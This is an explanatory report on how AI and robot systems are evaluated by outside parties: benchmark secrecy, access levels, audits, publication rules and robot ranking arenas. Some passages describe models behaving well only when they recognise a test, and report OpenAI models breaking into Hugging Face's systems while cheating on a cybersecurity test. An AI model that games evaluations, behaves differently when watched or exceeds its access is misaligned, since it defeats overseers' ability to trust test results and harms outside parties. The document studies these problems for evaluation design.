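Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

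The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions in the held-back set. His objection is reasonable, because a company that has the questions could in principle work out the answers. The early FrontierMath scores for o3 also came from tests that OpenAI ran without Epoch AI.

Later results at least allow a rough check for an unfair advantage. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026, Epoch AI tested the Pro version itself and compared its scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on the rest:

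| | Problems | Solutions OpenAI had | Score on those | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 48 | 28 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* notes that neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. That is reassuring, but with only 53 held-back problems in the first three tiers, the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A smaller advantage could easily go unnoticed and still change the ranking of two closely matched models.

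OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the current version, from June 2026, and Epoch AI now states this beside the results. The dispute matters less now for the hardest problems, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which is too high to come only from problems the company had seen. Epoch AI has also changed the terms for a newer set of unsolved problems. Companies can pay for access to the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on those problems promises uniform access and no exclusive rights for any company.

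### Could an AI model behave differently under test?

Somebody at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised the test, but an AI model might not need such code. If test tasks differ from ordinary ones in some regular way, a model could learn during training to treat them differently, without its developer intending it or noticing.

A model's ability to recognise tests would damage some tests more than others. A model can't prove a theorem just by recognising that the theorem is part of a test, although it could perform below its ability. Tests of conduct are more vulnerable. An agent could refuse harmful requests whenever a task looks like a test and accept some of them otherwise. It would get an excellent safety score, and repeated runs at different sites would reproduce that score, just as repeated laboratory tests would have reproduced the low emissions that Volkswagen's cars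 showed in testing.

Models can also pursue a score in ways the tester did not intend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. This incident is evidence of cheating, but it does not show that models behave better when observed. To show that, a tester would have to compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in ordinary use.

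### What the defences cost

#### Keeping the questions secret

A sequestered test withholds its items so that developers cannot prepare for them. NIST began one, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Organisations with unpublished data supply a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party.

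In the first three tests, models interpret images. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, one test has 641 trials on the control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events. NIST publishes the results of every system submitted and names the organisation behind it, so a company can't enter 27 versions and reveal only one.

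Entry is voluntary, and AITE is still very small, with results from a single example model at launch. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. None of the three tests involves an agent working through a long task, so AITE does not yet show how well the approach would work for agents.

Developers and data owners have to trust NIST with their models and data, which it protects under federal rules for sensitive but unclassified information. Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model runs on its maker's own computers, because the maker then receives every question. Singh and colleagues note that a company serving its own model to Arena can collect all the requests that users send to the model.

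Epoch AI protected the FrontierMath questions when it tested DeepSeek-V3.2 by using a copy of the model on another company's servers, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains. Those servers failed so often that Epoch AI tested the model on a random sample of 100 problems from the first three tiers instead of all 290, which made the score less certain. This option exists only for models that other companies can run.

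#### Varying the test

If IIHS had randomly chosen which side of each car to crash, a maker could not have relied on strengthening only one. But cars hit on different sides would have taken different tests, so buyers could not have compared them fairly. Crashing both sides solves that problem but requires another car.

The same trade-off applies to questions. If a model can solve 60% of a large pool and the tester draws 50 questions at random, random selection alone gives the model's score a standard deviation of about 7 points. Giving rivals the same questions makes the comparison fairer, but the tester then needs a new draw for the next round, which requires a large pool.

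#### Limiting entries and testing what customers get

A limit on private entries takes few resources to run and reduces the benefit of luck, but it also denies developers early feedback that could help them make honest improvements to a model. Publishing every score would do more to discourage developers from selecting their best results, but it might also lead companies to stop testing unfinished models in public.

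Testers can prevent a maker from sending a specially prepared copy by buying the product through ordinary channels, as crash-test bodies do with cars already on sale. Arena gets some of the same protection by requiring models to be publicly available. However, this delays the final result until customers already have the product. Testers can take a car away once they buy it, but a commercial AI model usually stays on its maker's computers, where the maker can change it.

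Ordinary purchase would not have exposed Volkswagen, because customers and regulators had cars with the same software.

#### Testing again, and looking at ordinary use

A retest is most useful when it differs from the original test. New votes after a model's release correct a score that was high by luck, and crashing the other side of a car reveals weaknesses there. Repeating an emissions test exactly would have revealed nothing. The tester must pay for each new check, and makers may complain that the rules changed after they designed their products.

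Comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use is the most direct defence against a product that recognises tests, but it is slow. IIHS used crashes from 2012 to 2020 to find out whether small overlap ratings predicted deaths, and by the end of that period many of the cars were no longer on sale. Records of AI agents in use would accumulate much faster, but the developer usually holds them, and they may contain customers' private information. Real tasks also vary in difficulty, so a lower success rate in use does not by itself prove that a model behaved differently under test.

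Real incidents can suggest better tests. OpenAI based a new evaluation for GPT-6 Astra on an incident at Hugging Face. That evaluation is a first-party test because OpenAI developed the model, but an outside tester could also base tests on real incidents.

### Open tests and secret ones

NIST publishes its robot tests so that makers can practise, but it hides the data in AITE. Both choices make sense, because a robot that practises on the stairs gets better at stairs, while a model that has memorised 641 answers about quantum dots may be no better at answering a new question. An open test works well when practising for it is nearly the same as practising for the job, and badly when a developer's system can learn the answers without learning the skill.

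When a test is secret, few people can check it for mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems (42%), according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By then, companies had been quoting scores on the test for about a year and a half. Open tests contain mistakes too, but outsiders can look for them, and companies that score badly have a strong reason to do so. When Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faulty tasks, outsiders could find them and publish the repairs.

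People who rely on a secret test also have to trust its keeper to disclose who paid for it, who owns it and who has seen it. OpenAI was the only developer that could practise on FrontierMath's problems and check them. The test would have been more neutral if no developer had seen the problems, and arguably also if every developer had.

One compromise is to keep a test secret until everyone has taken it and then publish everything. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, does this with new problems in each round. In October 2026 it gave five AI systems 24 hours each for ten problems, and thirty experts then graded the anonymised answers. First Proof (2026) published the problems, solutions, referees' reports and system logs about ten days after testing began. Anyone can now check the grading, and none of the problems had appeared in an earlier round.

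The approach takes a lot of expert time, and ten problems are too few to distinguish between systems of similar ability. Using new problems also makes progress harder to measure. The best system solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round, but the problems were different, so some of the gain could be due to an easier set.

Another solution is to publish questions that nobody has answered. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 for each. A computer program checks the proofs, so the test needs no answer key, and users don't have to trust anyone to guard one. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The protection weakens over time, since Epoch AI expects published solutions to end up in later models' training data. The method also requires a way to check an answer that nobody knew beforehand.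 A computer can check a formal proof much more easily than it can judge a folded towel or an agent's handling of a customer's complaint.

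## What must a developer reveal, and who sees the results?

An outsider needs the developer's permission to look inside a commercial AI model. Showing an evaluator more lets them conclude more, but it also makes a leak more damaging. An evaluator who only sends requests to a model can leak little more than its answers, while one who could copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could give a rival the whole product.

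Evaluators can also leak secrets from memory. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who reviews several AI companies may unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

### Three levels of access

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time to work. Black-box access lets evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and retrain it on their own data. White-box access lets them see everything that happens inside the model.

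| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Answers and written reasoning, versions without safety training, the developer's standing instructions to the model; at least 20 working days | Whether the model has obvious weaknesses or dangerous abilities |
| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1 plus retraining, the probability of each word, and a detailed account of the developer's own test methods; at least 20 working days | How much harm a determined user could get out of it, and how well the safeguards hold |
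| AL3 (white-box) | AL2 plus the model's internal activity, a breakdown of its training data and full internal test reports; more than 20 working days | Whether it hides abilities that its answers don't show, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

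Word probabilities are an example of what the second level adds. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. An evaluator who can see the word probabilities can multiply them to get the answer's probability, but has to guess its wording first.

The main argument for white-box access is that some models can recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need to look inside such models. Asking more black-box questions wouldn't help much if a model recognised those as tests too.

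Each higher level of access also gives a thief more to steal. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and some of its design. A criminal could use records of a retraining experiment to learn how to get around the safeguards. An evaluator with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model.

Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably contain these risks. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a controlled interface, accounts can expire automatically, and evaluators can read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. They think companies can achieve AL2 now, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

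Developers may find it easier to give evaluators more time than more information. The code treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of two Anthropic models in 2025 had about a week. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and they can't make much use of extra documents. An evaluator with one week would probably gain more from three more weeks than from a description of the training data.

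### From one model to a whole company

White-box access to one model doesn't let an evaluator determine whether the company has another model or stores the first model's weights safely. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose grading an audit's conclusion on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The auditor takes less on trust at higher levels.

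| Level | What the auditor does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with limited internal information | Obvious dangerous abilities, gaps between policies and paperwork | Deliberate concealment, practice that differs from the paperwork |
| AAL-2 | Spends months on grey-box tests, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
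| AAL-3 | Stays for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4 | Checks continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company states. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers get. This second check catches the kind of model swap Arena worried about after Llama 4.

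Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for companies near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was technically ready in January 2026. AAL-3 would also require funding from outside the company, such as a pooled fund.

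These sums are small for a leading AI company, so cost alone is a poor excuse for refusing AAL-2. But several co-authors work for organisations that could gain business from compulsory audits, among them Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories.

The two scales also don't match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include access to a model's raw word scores in AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class the same access as grey-box. A company that advertises "level 1" should say which scale it is using.

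### What access doesn't settle

After leading AI companies promised to let outside evaluators into their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to make the results useful. The title is right, because a developer could open every file to evaluators and still learn nothing about safety if nobody had agreed what would count as a bad result.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, sees this problem in audits of whether a company might lose control of its models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she argues that companies seldom make structured claims that an outsider could prove wrong. Methods for measuring the risk are also unsettled, and a good score may only mean that the model learned in training to game the test.

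A black-box evaluator can test the claim that an agent deletes files without permission in fewer than one task in 1,000. About 3,000 representative tasks in a row without such a deletion would support it with 95% confidence, provided the agent didn't know it was being tested. The claim that an agent is safe is too vague to check, even with white-box access.

Still, evaluators cannot get some evidence without better access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in occurred well before the model was finished, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it is preparing to do the work itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

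A developer may also refuse access. Kalkar and colleagues would let it propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator's report would separate what passed, what failed and what nobody could assess, and "insufficient evidence" would be a valid finding. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the developer, much as NIST tells robot buyers to treat a missing result as a failure.

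### The DeWitt clause

A well-supported finding is of little use to buyers if the evaluator can't publish it. In 1983 David DeWitt, of the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a benchmark for database software, and Oracle's product did badly. As database researchers tell the story, Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, called DeWitt's department and demanded that it fire him. DeWitt kept his job, but Oracle changed its licence to forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other vendors copied this "DeWitt clause".

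Customers could still test the software privately, but each had to repeat work that others had already done. Unravelling also could not start, because when every vendor's licence bans publication, buyers can infer nothing about any one vendor from a lack of published results.

Vendors still wanted to advertise their systems' speed. In 1985 Jim Gray, of Tandem Computers, and two dozen others proposed a common test modelled on a bank's cash transactions. Vendors ran it on their systems but left out parts that slowed them down, such as the network of terminals, so their figures could not be compared.

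In 1988 the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to found the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its members agree on a detailed specification that covers the price of the whole system as well as its speed. A vendor runs the test on its own equipment, and an auditor certified by the TPC checks the work. The vendor then publishes a full report of the configuration and settings, and rivals have 60 days to challenge it.

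Under the ISO/IEC definitions, this is a first-party test with an outside check by an auditor the vendor hires. Having the vendor pay the auditor is less dangerous here than the issuer-pays model was in credit ratings, because a lenient auditor's work goes directly to competitors who know the technology and want to find mistakes.

The TPC has had to enforce its rules and add new ones. In 1993 a consultancy accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database just to raise its score. Oracle replied that no rule forbade this, so the TPC added one. In 2009 the TPC fined Oracle $10,000, a trivial sum for the company, for advertising that it had beaten IBM before it published a result. The publicity may have hurt Oracle more than the fine.

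The TPC never gave buyers the freedom that DeWitt had used. Vendors can decline to enter, and they tend to publish when they expect to look good. DeWitt clauses also remained in use alongside the TPC, and Databricks made a point of dropping its own as late as 2021.

### Testing an AI product without permission

Some AI licences have gone further than Oracle's. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) reports that a prominent law school nearly signed an AI platform contract that prohibited any "test or review". Read literally, the clause would have barred the school from even checking privately whether the product worked. The vendor removed it after last-minute negotiations, so it may have been standard wording that nobody felt strongly about, but a smaller customer might not have noticed it.

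US federal agencies have more protection. Under White House procurement guidance from 2025, they are not to sign contracts that would stop them from testing AI used in high-stakes or public-facing work. But agencies still need funding to run the tests. Ho and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses in 2024 that affected people's rights, and none of them appeared in its evaluation plan for 2025.

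Outside researchers usually test a product through an ordinary account, without negotiating a contract, and the company can restrict that account. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists legal claims they may face, including copyright infringement, breach of contract and bypassing a product's controls. A researcher who finds a serious fault may therefore keep quiet about it even if the company never sues.

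*Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers called for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for good-faith research. Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, explained that existing protections for software testers cover security flaws but don't clearly extend to bias or harmful answers. A researcher who tricks a model into leaking passwords could therefore have better protection than one who shows that it insults disabled users.

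Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors and researchers only if they follow established good practice, because a blanket exemption would also shelter people who call their attacks research. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 is broader in one way, as it would protect licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That would stop a rich developer from using a lawsuit to silence a small evaluator, but it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an IVO that had carelessly passed it.

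Connecticut's pilot programme lets a company that passes verification use that fact as supporting evidence in a civil case. This gives firms a reason to join, but it also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

### Who could keep a finding quiet?

Permission to test still leaves open who reads the result, and when. Each of the usual rules gives someone a different opportunity to suppress it:

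| Rule | What happens | Who could suppress a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone sees every result | Nobody after the test, but a nervous developer may stay away |
| Right to comment | The developer sees a draft and answers it | The developer, if the evaluator fears losing future work or access |
| Redaction | The public gets a version without sensitive details | Whoever decides what is sensitive |
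| Delay | The developer gets time to fix the fault first | The developer, unless there is a fixed deadline |
| Tiered reports | Different readers get different versions | Mainly the oversight body, which sees the full report |

A right to comment is useful because evaluators make mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors at set points and recording their objections beside the auditor's response. Readers could then see whether a criticism disappeared after the company complained. For redaction, they suggest that the company publish a summary and the auditor attest that it is fair, with arbitration if the two disagree. The attestation is a safeguard because the auditor can refuse to sign.

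Some delay in publishing a finding is sensible when it would help criminals. Security researchers have settled customs for whom to tell about a software flaw and when to publish it. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that AI has no equivalent. If a flaw affects a model that hundreds of other companies have built into their products, it isn't clear which of them the researcher should warn.

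Kalkar and colleagues' tiered plan is the most detailed. Take their school tutoring program again, and suppose an IVO finds that it gives wrong answers to younger pupils:

- The tutoring company and the body that oversees IVOs get the full findings, with an exception for the model developer's trade secrets, which the company does not see. If someone has to act, the regulator or a court gets the whole record too.
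- An arbitrator or a panel of other IVOs gets only the parts that concern a dispute.
- The developer of the underlying model learns what concerns its model, but not the tutoring company's confidential information.
- Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
- The public gets a statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

NIST's partly anonymised charts for response robots are a simpler version of the same idea. Under the tiered plan, the tutoring company can fix the fault or contest the finding, but it can't suppress the report on its own, and any unresolved problem stays on the record. How much parents learn would depend on how specific the public statement was. They would learn very little from "Passed, with limitations for some age groups", even though it would be accurate.

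Competitors also get only that statement. The TPC instead gives rivals the full report, because they are most likely to spot errors that make a result look too good. An AI company could not safely publish everything about its safeguards, but it could add the settings, the number of runs and the scoring rules to the public tier, which would let rivals check much of the work. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, already covers disclosure of limits on access and publication, so readers at least know when someone else controlled what they see.

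### When rivals share a building

Before testing begins at a physical site, the organiser should settle who pays if a humanoid falls off the stairs and damages a rival's machine or injures a technician. A reasonable rule is for each maker to insure against the harm its robot causes and accept the risk to the robot itself, unless the site's equipment was at fault. Euro NCAP's laboratories similarly pay for a new test when the mistake was theirs.

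Makers will also want to know who holds the robot overnight, because its memory may contain the policy that controls it, which could be worth far more than the hardware. Locked storage, a log of everyone who enters, and a rule about who may open or photograph the robot would address most of this concern. The agreement should also specify who keeps the sensor recordings after testing.

Competition law matters when rival developers meet to write the test rules. They can discuss how high a stair in a test should be, but they should not discuss prices, customers or launch dates. An agenda, minutes and a lawyer in the room help keep the discussion to permitted topics.

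Companies can also break the law by manipulating how test rules are set. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a new safety code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change. It failed by 394 to 390. A plastic conduit maker sued the largest steel conduit producer, Allied Tube, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the ruling against Allied Tube.

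## How are rival robot AI systems compared today?

A robot's policy is software, so its developer can enter a comparison without sending a robot to a shared test site. The developer can send the policy to someone who has robots, or keep the policy on their own server and control the test robot over the internet. Either way, someone else has to own the robots, set out the objects and judge the results.

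### One laboratory with all the robots

*Real Robot Challenge* (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest run by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany. The institute built eight robots, each with three fingers for handling small objects. Teams anywhere could submit code, which ran automatically on a randomly chosen robot. In 2020, seven teams got through a qualifying round in simulation and used about 250 hours of robot time.

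A central laboratory can correct a measurement problem for everyone at once. When the cameras couldn't reliably track a narrow block's rotation around its long axis, the organisers stopped scoring that rotation.

In a later round described in *Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023), the organisers ranked teams by picking several robots, drawing random goals for each, and running every team's code on the same robots and goals. A stiff joint on one robot would therefore have affected every team. Teams also had to publish their training code. If two scores were close, the organisers considered the quality of the teams' written reports, which left some room for personal judgement.

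Teams in the 2020 contest got back all the sensor data from their runs and could train on it. In 2022 they got only scores, statistics and a video, because the contest tested learning from a fixed set of recordings. *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) set the same limit for TOTO, a test in which a robot arm scoops or pours loose material and is scored by the gram. An engineer supervised the runs, and results took about 12 hours. TOTO's organizers planned to publish a score for every attempt, without names. Publishing every score stops developers from hiding bad attempts, but without names a buyer can't tell whose policy did well.

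Newer central laboratories handle secrecy in different ways. *RoboChallenge* (2025) offers ten robots of four types and 30 tasks. The policy stays on the developer's computer and exchanges images and commands with the robot online, so developers don't have to hand over a trained model. The organisers release recordings of the tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) lets developers test in private, but to appear on its public ranking they must release the exact policy tested. This rule prevents a model swap like the one in the Llama 4 dispute, though developers can still test several versions privately and pick the best.

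### A test bench for $1,050

The bench that Huang and colleagues built in Dallas is cheap enough for each laboratory to have its own. It consists of a $200 robot arm, two cameras, a photographer's light box and a set of household objects. To set up a trial, the user overlays the live camera image on a reference photograph and moves the objects until the two match. Someone who had never seen the bench assembled one within an hour.

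Huang and colleagues then built a second bench elsewhere and tested four of their nine policies on it. The table shows the average success rates:

| Policy | Familiar tasks, first bench | Familiar tasks, second bench | Altered tasks, first bench | Altered tasks, second bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 21% | 22% | 8% | 10% |
| SmolVLA | 29% | 28% | 27% | 25% |
| π0 | 32% | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| π0.5 | 53% | 54% | 39% | 38% |

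Luck probably helped the two benches match within a point, because scores on the familiar tasks had a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points between rounds on the first bench. Individual tasks matched less well. For example, π0.5 stacked blocks successfully 33% of the time on the first bench and 60% on the second, though the second figure comes from only five attempts. The same research group ran both benches, so an unconnected laboratory might not match the results as closely. Small assembly mistakes can make a system fail. When the researchers added random errors of around five degrees to the arm's calibration, π0.5 missed the objects and failed all three tasks they tried.

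A cheap test bench lets developers run trials without having to trust a central laboratory, but it also lets them grade their own results. *ManipulationNet* (2026) tries to solve this by having laboratories run the trials and the organisers verify the results centrally. The laboratories use standard sets of objects and keep a live connection to a central server during trials, which is meant to stop anyone from submitting an old or edited video. RoboCupRescue planned a similar system for its remote competition.

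### Two anonymous policies, one after the other

Copying a bench exactly becomes harder as the number of tasks grows. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, therefore stopped trying to make sites alike. Seven universities in the United States, Canada and South Korea used the same model of robot arm in whatever rooms they had. Only the two runs within a comparison had to match:

1. An evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and reveals only their network addresses.
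2. The evaluator arranges some objects and writes an instruction, such as putting a cup in a bowl.
3. The robot follows policy A until it finishes or runs out of time.
4. The evaluator puts everything back as it was, and the robot follows policy B.
5. The evaluator gives each run a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better policy and explains the choice.
6. The results and recordings go to the central server, which combines them with everyone else's.

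The progress scores and the evaluator's preference often match, but in 11% of comparisons they didn't. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place and got the same score, but the evaluator preferred policy B because policy A seemed to drop the mouse on the way and had to pick it up again.

#### From pairs to a ranking

The usual way to turn such pairs into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a number for its ability. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their abilities:

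P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability of A − ability of B))

If A is one unit better than B, it wins 73% of the time. If B is also one unit better than C, the model predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A network can therefore rank many policies without running every pair on every task.

This simple model ignores task difficulty. Atreya and colleagues' version estimates hidden difficulty levels from the results and allows a policy to be unusually good or bad at some of them. The chance that a policy completes a task depends on the policy's ability minus the task's difficulty, and A wins clearly if it succeeds where B fails. Suppose A has an ability of 1 and B an ability of 0. On a very easy task, with a difficulty of −3, both nearly always succeed, and exactly one fails only 6% of the time. At a difficulty of 0.5, exactly one fails 53%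 of the time. Evaluators who choose tasks that are far too easy or too hard therefore get no clear winner from most of their comparisons.

RoboArena collected 612 pairwise comparisons among seven robot policies. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the task in each comparison, for a total of 4,284 runs. The researchers then ranked the policies by their average progress in these runs. The pairwise ranking agreed with this full ranking better than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 runs on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

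The comparison was slightly unfair to the conventional test, because the exhaustive ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the pairs. Running two policies per task saves a lot of time over running all seven, and the comparison is good evidence that little is lost by doing so, but it is much weaker evidence that fixed tests rank policies incorrectly.

### 5,699 comparisons in six weeks

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. The project uses four types of robot: the cheap SO-101 arm, the Franka research arm, the two-armed YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid.

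Five of the eight systems were robot policies. The other three were general-purpose AI agents (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7), which looked at the camera images and chose each movement through a software tool. The agents had no special training for the robots, yet in 901 comparisons between an agent and a robot policy, the agent made more progress in 394 and the policy in 265. The rest were ties.

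A ranking can make the systems seem more capable than they are. No system completed more than 13% of the tasks in any category. On tasks that operators rated 9 or 10 out of 10 for difficulty, the success rate was 0.4%.

#### How many comparisons are enough?

After some initial comparisons, RoboColosseum saves robot time by favouring the pairs of systems for which another result would reduce uncertainty most. If two pairs have equally variable results, one more comparison reduces uncertainty roughly 100 times as much for a pair with four results as for a pair with 100.

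With this method, 400 to 500 comparisons put about 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data did. Random pairing took about 1,000. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so 90% agreement still leaves about three in the wrong order, and a buyer may be choosing between the two systems in one of those pairs. Reaching 95% took about 4,755 randomly drawn comparisons. That sample contained most of the full data, so the two orderings were bound to agree fairly well.

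As a more demanding check, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and made a separate ranking from each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs for the Franka and the YAM but only 59% for the SO-101, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A developer that lost narrowly on the SO-101 would have good reason to ask for a retest at other sites.

#### A different winner on each robot

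In a separate part of the project, the five robot policies each learned 20 tasks, five per robot, from the same 100 demonstrations per task. Each then made 25 attempts. Ranked by average progress, they finished in this order:

| Policy | SO-101 | Franka | YAM | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| MolmoAct2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| G0.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
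| LingBot-VLA v2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues measure the agreement between these columns with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. They get 0.24 and call this weak agreement, but that overstates the result, since four random rankings would average 0.25. The low value is partly due to the humanoid, on which no policy completed any task, so its ranking depends entirely on partial progress. Without the humanoid, W rises to 0.51, while three random rankings would average 0.33. With only five policies, that is at most a hint of agreement.

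The robots' bodies may not be why the rankings differ, because each robot also had its own tasks and the locations varied. All five Franka tasks took place in one office in Shenzhen, while the humanoid worked in Malaysian homes. Whatever the cause, a company that buys a YAM shouldn't choose its policy from the SO-101 ranking.

The best choice of policy also depends on whether the buyer plans to train it further. On the Franka, π0.5 ranked last of the five policies when tested without extra training and first after learning from the demonstrations. Across the three robots tested both ways, only 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept the same order.

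### What blinding and pairing leave in

Testing both policies at the same site removes the effect of many differences between sites, but not of a quirk that hurts only one policy. The effects of such quirks should partly cancel out over many sites, unless most sites share the same one. Hiding the policies' names keeps evaluators from favouring a friend's policy or a famous company's.

Blinding isn't perfect, though. The AI agents in RoboColosseum wait for a distant server before every movement, so they act much more slowly than the robot policies. An operator could probably tell which kind of system was moving the arm, even without knowing which company made it. In RoboArena, developers can run their policies on their own servers, which receive the camera images during a test. A dishonest developer could recognise a colleague's laboratory in the images and tell the colleague which policy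 was the developer's own. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how well RoboArena copes with dishonest evaluators.

Evaluators also choose the tasks. If most of them ask robots to put cups in bowls, a policy that handles cups well will rise in the rankings, and neither blinding nor pairing will correct that. RoboColosseum's ranking model adjusts for task difficulty, using both the results and the operator's difficulty rating. But operators record that rating along with the results, so a task may seem harder to them after they have watched two robots fail at it.

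Dangerous behaviour barely shows up in the rankings. In RoboArena, a trained evaluator first tries each new policy in a few scenes, ready to intervene, and only policies that pass join the pool. This protects the robots, but policies that fail never appear in the ranking, so buyers get no warning about them there. RoboColosseum's operators stop a run that might cause damage and count it as a failure. They ended LingBot's trials with the YAM's drawer after one attempt and GR00T's with the microwave after nine, and scored the remaining attempts as zero. The results table marks these two cases, but the average score doesn't distinguish a policy that endangers the microwave from one that never moves. Reporting a separate count of safety stops for each policy would take almost no extra work.

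Rare failures are even harder to find. Each of the 5,699 comparisons used a different task, so they give little evidence of how reliably a robot does any one task. The tests with 25 attempts give better evidence. In one, π0.5 put a mug on a coaster all 25 times, but a policy that failed one time in nine would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. NIST's stair test has the same limitation, but buyers at least learn from it what level of reliability the robot has demonstrated.

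### Who owns the robots, and who has a favourite?

In RoboArena, universities provide the robots and evaluators, and a group that runs one comparison for the network earns one comparison of its own policy. Some institutions donate extra comparisons to researchers who have no robot. This arrangement costs little, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that networks of students and volunteers are difficult to keep going. RoboColosseum instead hires up to 30 full-time operators. A grant from Singapore's National Robotics Programme pays for the project, which has promised academic partners 10,000 free hours of testing. Nguyen and colleagues don't give a price for companies.

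Many of the people who run these tests have links to something being tested:

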